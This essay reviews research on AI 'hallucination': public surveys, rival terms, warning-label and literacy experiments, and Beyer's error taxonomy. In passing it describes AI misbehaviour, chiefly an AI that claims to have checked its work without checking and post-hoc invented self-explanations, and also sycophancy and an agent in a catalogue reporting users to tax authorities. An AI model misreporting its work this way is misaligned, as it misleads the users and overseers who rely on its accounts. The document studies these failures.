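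Two surveys suggest very different levels of public familiarity with the word "hallucination". *The Ongoing Challenges of AI Hallucinations* reports that 96% of 974 internet users surveyed by Tidio, a company that sells AI customer service, said they knew of AI hallucinations. In *New data exposes a critical literacy gap* (2026), a poll of 1,021 US adults by the public relations firm Bospar, only 23% chose the firm's description of hallucination as the usual cause of an AI's factual errors.

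Tidio asked respondents only whether they had heard of hallucinations, while Bospar asked its respondents to choose between a "predicted but incorrect sequence", bad data sources (26%), a coding error (30%) and a filtering rule. If those were the only options, the answers were split almost as evenly as guesses would be. The people who blamed bad data were partly right, since a model can repeat a myth from its training text.

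People can also know about the failure without knowing the word. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Most also thought it at least sometimes "makes up things that don't exist", which fairly describes an invented reference. The survey listed five kinds of mistake, but these did not include loops or groups of agents agreeing on a wrong answer.

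### What the word means

Specialists disagree about what "hallucination" means, which makes it hard to test whether the public understands the term. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites an audit of 103 research papers and a survey of 171 practitioners, which found a gap between researchers' definitions and what users experience. The Wikipedia article *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* quotes OpenAI describing hallucination in May 2023 as both a tendency to invent facts "in moments of uncertainty" and "a model's logical mistakes". A confident error in a proof would fit only the second description.

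Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Critics, including Østergaard and Nielbo (2023), call the term inaccurate for chatbots, because a chatbot that invents a reference has not perceived anything, and worry that it stigmatises patients. In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (2023), Hatem, Simmons and Thornton proposed "AI misinformation" as a replacement that would avoid the stigma.

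"Misinformation" fits AI hallucinations if it covers any content that contradicts the best available evidence, including honest mistakes. *New sources of inaccuracy* adopts that broad definition but argues that hallucinations differ technically and conceptually from human misinformation. Using the same word for both would hide that difference. Many people also associate misinformation with political lies, so the label could lead them to expect the wrong kind of error from a chatbot.

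Researchers could test the claim about stigma by giving people the same news story with either "hallucinated" or "made up" in it, then measuring their attitudes to people who hear voices. If "hallucinated" led to worse attitudes, that would be a good reason to change the word, even if the change didn't help users catch errors.

"Confabulation" is the most common alternative to "hallucination". According to the Wikipedia article, the journalist Benj Edwards argued that some metaphor is still necessary and suggested this one for "creative gap-filling". The term fits an invented birthday, but not a summary that gives the wrong month when the document stated the right one. It also comes from neuropsychology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented material, so the objection about stigma might apply to it too.

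Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) prefer "bullshit", which in philosophy means talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises their argument, the model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. The word is a useful warning against treating fluency as evidence, because it applies to the process behind right answers as well as wrong ones. But a model's confidence can track its accuracy fairly well, as OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed, so "indifferent" may go too far. The word also attributes an attitude to a program, the kind of description that critics of "hallucination" wanted to avoid.

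The case for keeping "hallucination" is that a familiar word warns people quickly. Tidio's 96% figure gives this some support, although people may overstate what they know. A better test would be to put each rival word into the same warning and count the errors readers catch.

Some researchers now keep the word "hallucination" but divide it into narrower categories. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, distinguishes semantic illusion, confabulation and expressed uncertainty. This seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps a word that many people already know while giving specialists more precise terms for choosing a fix.

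Human-like words might also affect whom people blame, because "the AI hallucinated" makes the machine sound responsible. Blaming the machine has not worked as a legal defence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. Courts have also punished lawyers for submitting invented citations they had failed to check. These rulings don't show whom the public blames. Testing whether wording affects that would require an experiment that varies the wording while keeping the error the same.

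### "Going rogue" and "AI psychosis"

Watson and Hessami described *Psychopathia Machinalis* as "an analogical instrument" for analysing failures. Live Science quoted that phrase near the end of its article and called the project partly speculative. But its headline was about 32 ways AI can "go rogue", from "hallucinating answers to a complete misalignment with humanity".

"Going rogue" reasonably describes the six disorders in which a system abandons or replaces its values, but it is a poor description of a chatbot that gives terse replies or gets a citation wrong. The headline also suggests that inventing a reference is a mild form of revolt against humanity.

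The catalogue's own language made it easy for the article to connect Übermenschal Ascendancy, which it described as perhaps the scariest behaviour, with AI overthrowing humanity. The article did not mention that the catalogue's example was an agent trying to report its findings to the tax authorities. Readers who expect malfunction to look like rebellion could easily overlook a polite, well-written answer that is false.

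"AI psychosis" causes a different confusion because it refers to people. It is an informal name, not an official diagnosis, for delusions that develop or get worse while someone is using a chatbot. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also uses "psychosis" to describe people. According to the article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking in their chats. That figure combines two conditions and doesn't show that the chatbot caused either.

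"AI psychosis" refers to a condition in a person, but someone who has learned that an "AI hallucination" is a fault in a machine might reasonably assume that "AI psychosis" is a worse one. They might then check the AI's answers when they should be getting help for a person. *Psychopathia Machinalis* makes the distinction less clear by including Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome, which a user and an AI can share.

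### Spotting errors

A general warning can help people notice false answers, but only slightly. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people 18 answers each. Six were genuine, six contained a subtle falsehood and six an obvious one. In one set, the correct answer was "white", the subtle version said pale violet and the obvious version said neon green. Half the participants also saw a warning that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

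| Kind of answer | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehood | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Obvious falsehood | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The average participant caught 4.4 of the 12 false answers without the warning and 5.3 with it. The warning did not make people noticeably more suspicious of genuine answers, so the gain was not just general distrust. However, GPT-3.5 was instructed to write the false answers, and the errors that a current model makes without being told to may be harder to spot.

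Encouraging people to distrust AI can harm their performance on a task. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Explaining how an AI system works does not guarantee that people will recognise its errors either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some final-year school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not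 significantly reduce this rate. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, the text made students ignore correct suggestions more often.

Practice may work better than reading. For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues ran a two-hour workshop in a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common problems in chatbot answers, then practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, they and a group that had not attended worked on science problems with a chatbot. After using a vague question that the researchers had supplied, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

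This is the most encouraging result for teaching people about failures, but it has weaknesses. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Only 116 pupils remained in the analysis, and 27 who took the workshop missed the test. The workshop also combined several kinds of teaching, so the discussion of common problems may have contributed little.

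*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people with more chatbot literacy were more likely to reach the right answer, and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to. But people who know more about chatbots may also know more about the subjects of the questions.

### Describing where a system fails

None of these experiments taught people a set of failure types. Cabrera, Perer and Hong came closest in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They gave 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's answers. Others saw the answers plus a note whenever a case was of a type the AI handled badly, for example a note giving the model's accuracy on that type as only 20%.

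People with the notes did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images. They did not do significantly better overall, on any of the three tasks, than people who had the AI's answers without notes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

For two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who had only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes, while those who also had the notes corrected them. Participants could see the difference between the birds once they had a reason to look. For hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in the cases they described, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still couldn't tell a fake review from a real one.

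Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions in this experiment improved error checking and appropriate reliance across all three tasks, which is more than the results support. Their wider conclusion is still plausible. In their review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

A note beside a woodpecker is also much easier to use than a taxonomy, because with a taxonomy the user has to remember a category such as "confabulation" and recognise that the case belongs to it, often while thinking about something else.

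### Acting on a warning

Noticing a possible error is useful only if it changes what someone does. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the warning disliked false answers more often than people who didn't, but were just as willing to like and share them.

Of 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% said they checked what AI told them at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That habit would catch the neon green answer but probably not a false reference with plausible authors and page numbers. The researchers did not observe anyone checking, and people may give the answer that sounds responsible.

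The same respondents disliked statements that AI can make mistakes and preferred reminders to verify the results, though some asked how to do that. An instruction's popularity doesn't prove that it works, but "search for the title of this paper" at least gives the reader a specific step to take. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may also stop noticing standard disclaimers or take them as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

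The largest test of a label for a specific failure concerns sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others, the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being. The table shows how many standard deviations each label moved the average, compared with no label.

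| Measure | Label describing sycophancy | Label that added the harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's moral qualities | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three changes were statistically significant but small, and the last two were not significant. With a difference of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

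The experiment shows that any benefit from the labels was small, but not that there was none. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. However, people's belief that they were in the right fell almost as much as perceived objectivity did. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. Of the four results in the bottom two rows, only the second label's effect on the intention to repair the relationship met that standard.

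Warnings about persuasion seem to do more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. About 79% of those who saw this notice recalled it correctly. Among people who saw no label, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI, so almost nobody would learn anything from a label that only identifies a chatbot as AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a short general warning before the conversation helped protect people against persuasion.

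The difference may arise because a persuasive chatbot argues for something the user doesn't yet believe, which a warned user can resist, while a sycophantic one supports what the user already thinks. Researchers could test this by giving the same chatbot both roles and using equally specific warnings.

Education can also make people less inclined to ask a chatbot risky questions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults without university degrees to see a short animation, a set of images or neither. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average intention to ask ChatGPT risky health questions was about 3.1 without the material, 2.7 with the images and 2.4 with the animation. Intentions to ask low-risk questions did not change, so the material had not discouraged all questions. The trial measured intentions,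 which people do not always act on.

### How to test a taxonomy on the public

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people use AI that can be wrong. None of them taught participants a taxonomy of failures and then measured how many errors they caught. Only two examined whether people became sceptical. Most measured whether people followed the AI's answer, so it is unclear whether those who rejected a wrong answer had noticed the error.

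A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, each spending the same time on its material:

1. general information about AI, with no mention of failures
2. a warning that AI makes mistakes
3. plain descriptions of common failures, such as "it keeps redoing work it has finished"
4. the same descriptions with psychiatric names attached

A week later, everyone would read the same set of transcripts. Half would contain an invented reference, a loop or a group of agents that drops a correct objection. The other half would be sound but include things that look similar, such as a genuine but obscure paper, an agent renaming 500 different files, or a group that agrees for good reasons. Comparing the last two groups of readers would show whether adding the psychiatric names to the descriptions helps people recognise malfunction.

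The test must include sound transcripts as well as faulty ones, because training could make people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Suppose untrained people flag 5 of 10 faulty transcripts and 2 of 10 sound ones, while trained people flag 7 and 4. The trained group catches two more faulty transcripts but also wrongly flags two more sound ones. If each person judged a single faulty transcript, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 385 people in each group. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several.

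The experiment should also let participants act, for example by searching for a reference, stopping the agent, asking to see the objector's message or accepting the result. They could receive a small payment for correct work and a penalty for wasted time. Some transcripts should contain failures the participants had not been taught, because a person who has learned three labels might overlook a fourth kind of failure.

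### A vocabulary for reporting faults

A label might also help users tell a developer what went wrong. Beyer (2026), in *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, proposes 22 named patterns for this purpose. Beyer complains that "hallucination" has become a catch-all that tells users no more than "here be monsters" on an old map, and divides it into six patterns:

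| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Citation drift | Details become less accurate as the output gets longer |
| Confidence calibration | The AI sounds equally sure whether it is right or guessing |
| Completeness illusion | It presents a partial analysis as complete |
| Interpolation error | It fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible |
| Retrieval contamination | It brings in associations from training that don't apply |
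| Verification-induced fabrication | When asked to check its work, it confirms it without checking |

Most users can't see what caused a hallucination. A lawyer who finds a false citation on page 30 of a draft could label it citation drift, interpolation error or retrieval contamination, but couldn't tell from the draft which label was correct. The lawyer can know that the AI said it had checked the citation and that the case does not exist.

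The evidence for the 22 patterns is thin. They come from one person, Beyer, working with one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on one legal project of more than 660 hours. Beyer recorded only errors that stopped work, and acknowledges that nobody has measured whether different people would apply the labels consistently. Beyer also predicted five chains in which one kind of error would lead to another, but none has appeared.

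Beyer often asked Claude what kind of mistake it had just made and took some of the names from its answers, even though Beyer warns that a model's explanation of its own error is usually a plausible story made up afterwards. Beyer calls this "Retrospective Coherence Bias" and identifies it as Pattern T, one of the 22 patterns, but in the list itself T is "step repetition" and the bias does not appear. Two people who reported "Pattern T" could therefore mean different things.

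Even "step repetition" is ambiguous. In MAST it refers to repetition within one task, while Beyer uses it for an AI that repeats a mistake in a new session. An engineer given only the label might look for a loop that never happened. The list has no label for groupthink, which one person working with one model could not have seen.

Beyer's notes on when to expect each pattern may be more useful than the names. In one, Beyer advises users to watch for the wrong jurisdiction's rules when the AI drafts a procedural document from scratch. As with the notes in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, users learn where to look before they have found an error.

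People can describe failures without a special vocabulary. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 58 students made 152 comments about hallucinations they had met, and the researchers later sorted these using 42 tags. Users could likewise fill in a fault-reporting form with what they asked for, what happened and how they knew it was wrong, and the developer could then assign the label using the execution trace.

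Researchers could test whether Beyer's names improve on this by giving engineers reports of the same faults with and without the names, and timing how long the engineers take to reproduce each fault. Some of the names should be wrong, since users would sometimes choose the wrong one, to see how much a mistaken label slows the engineers down.
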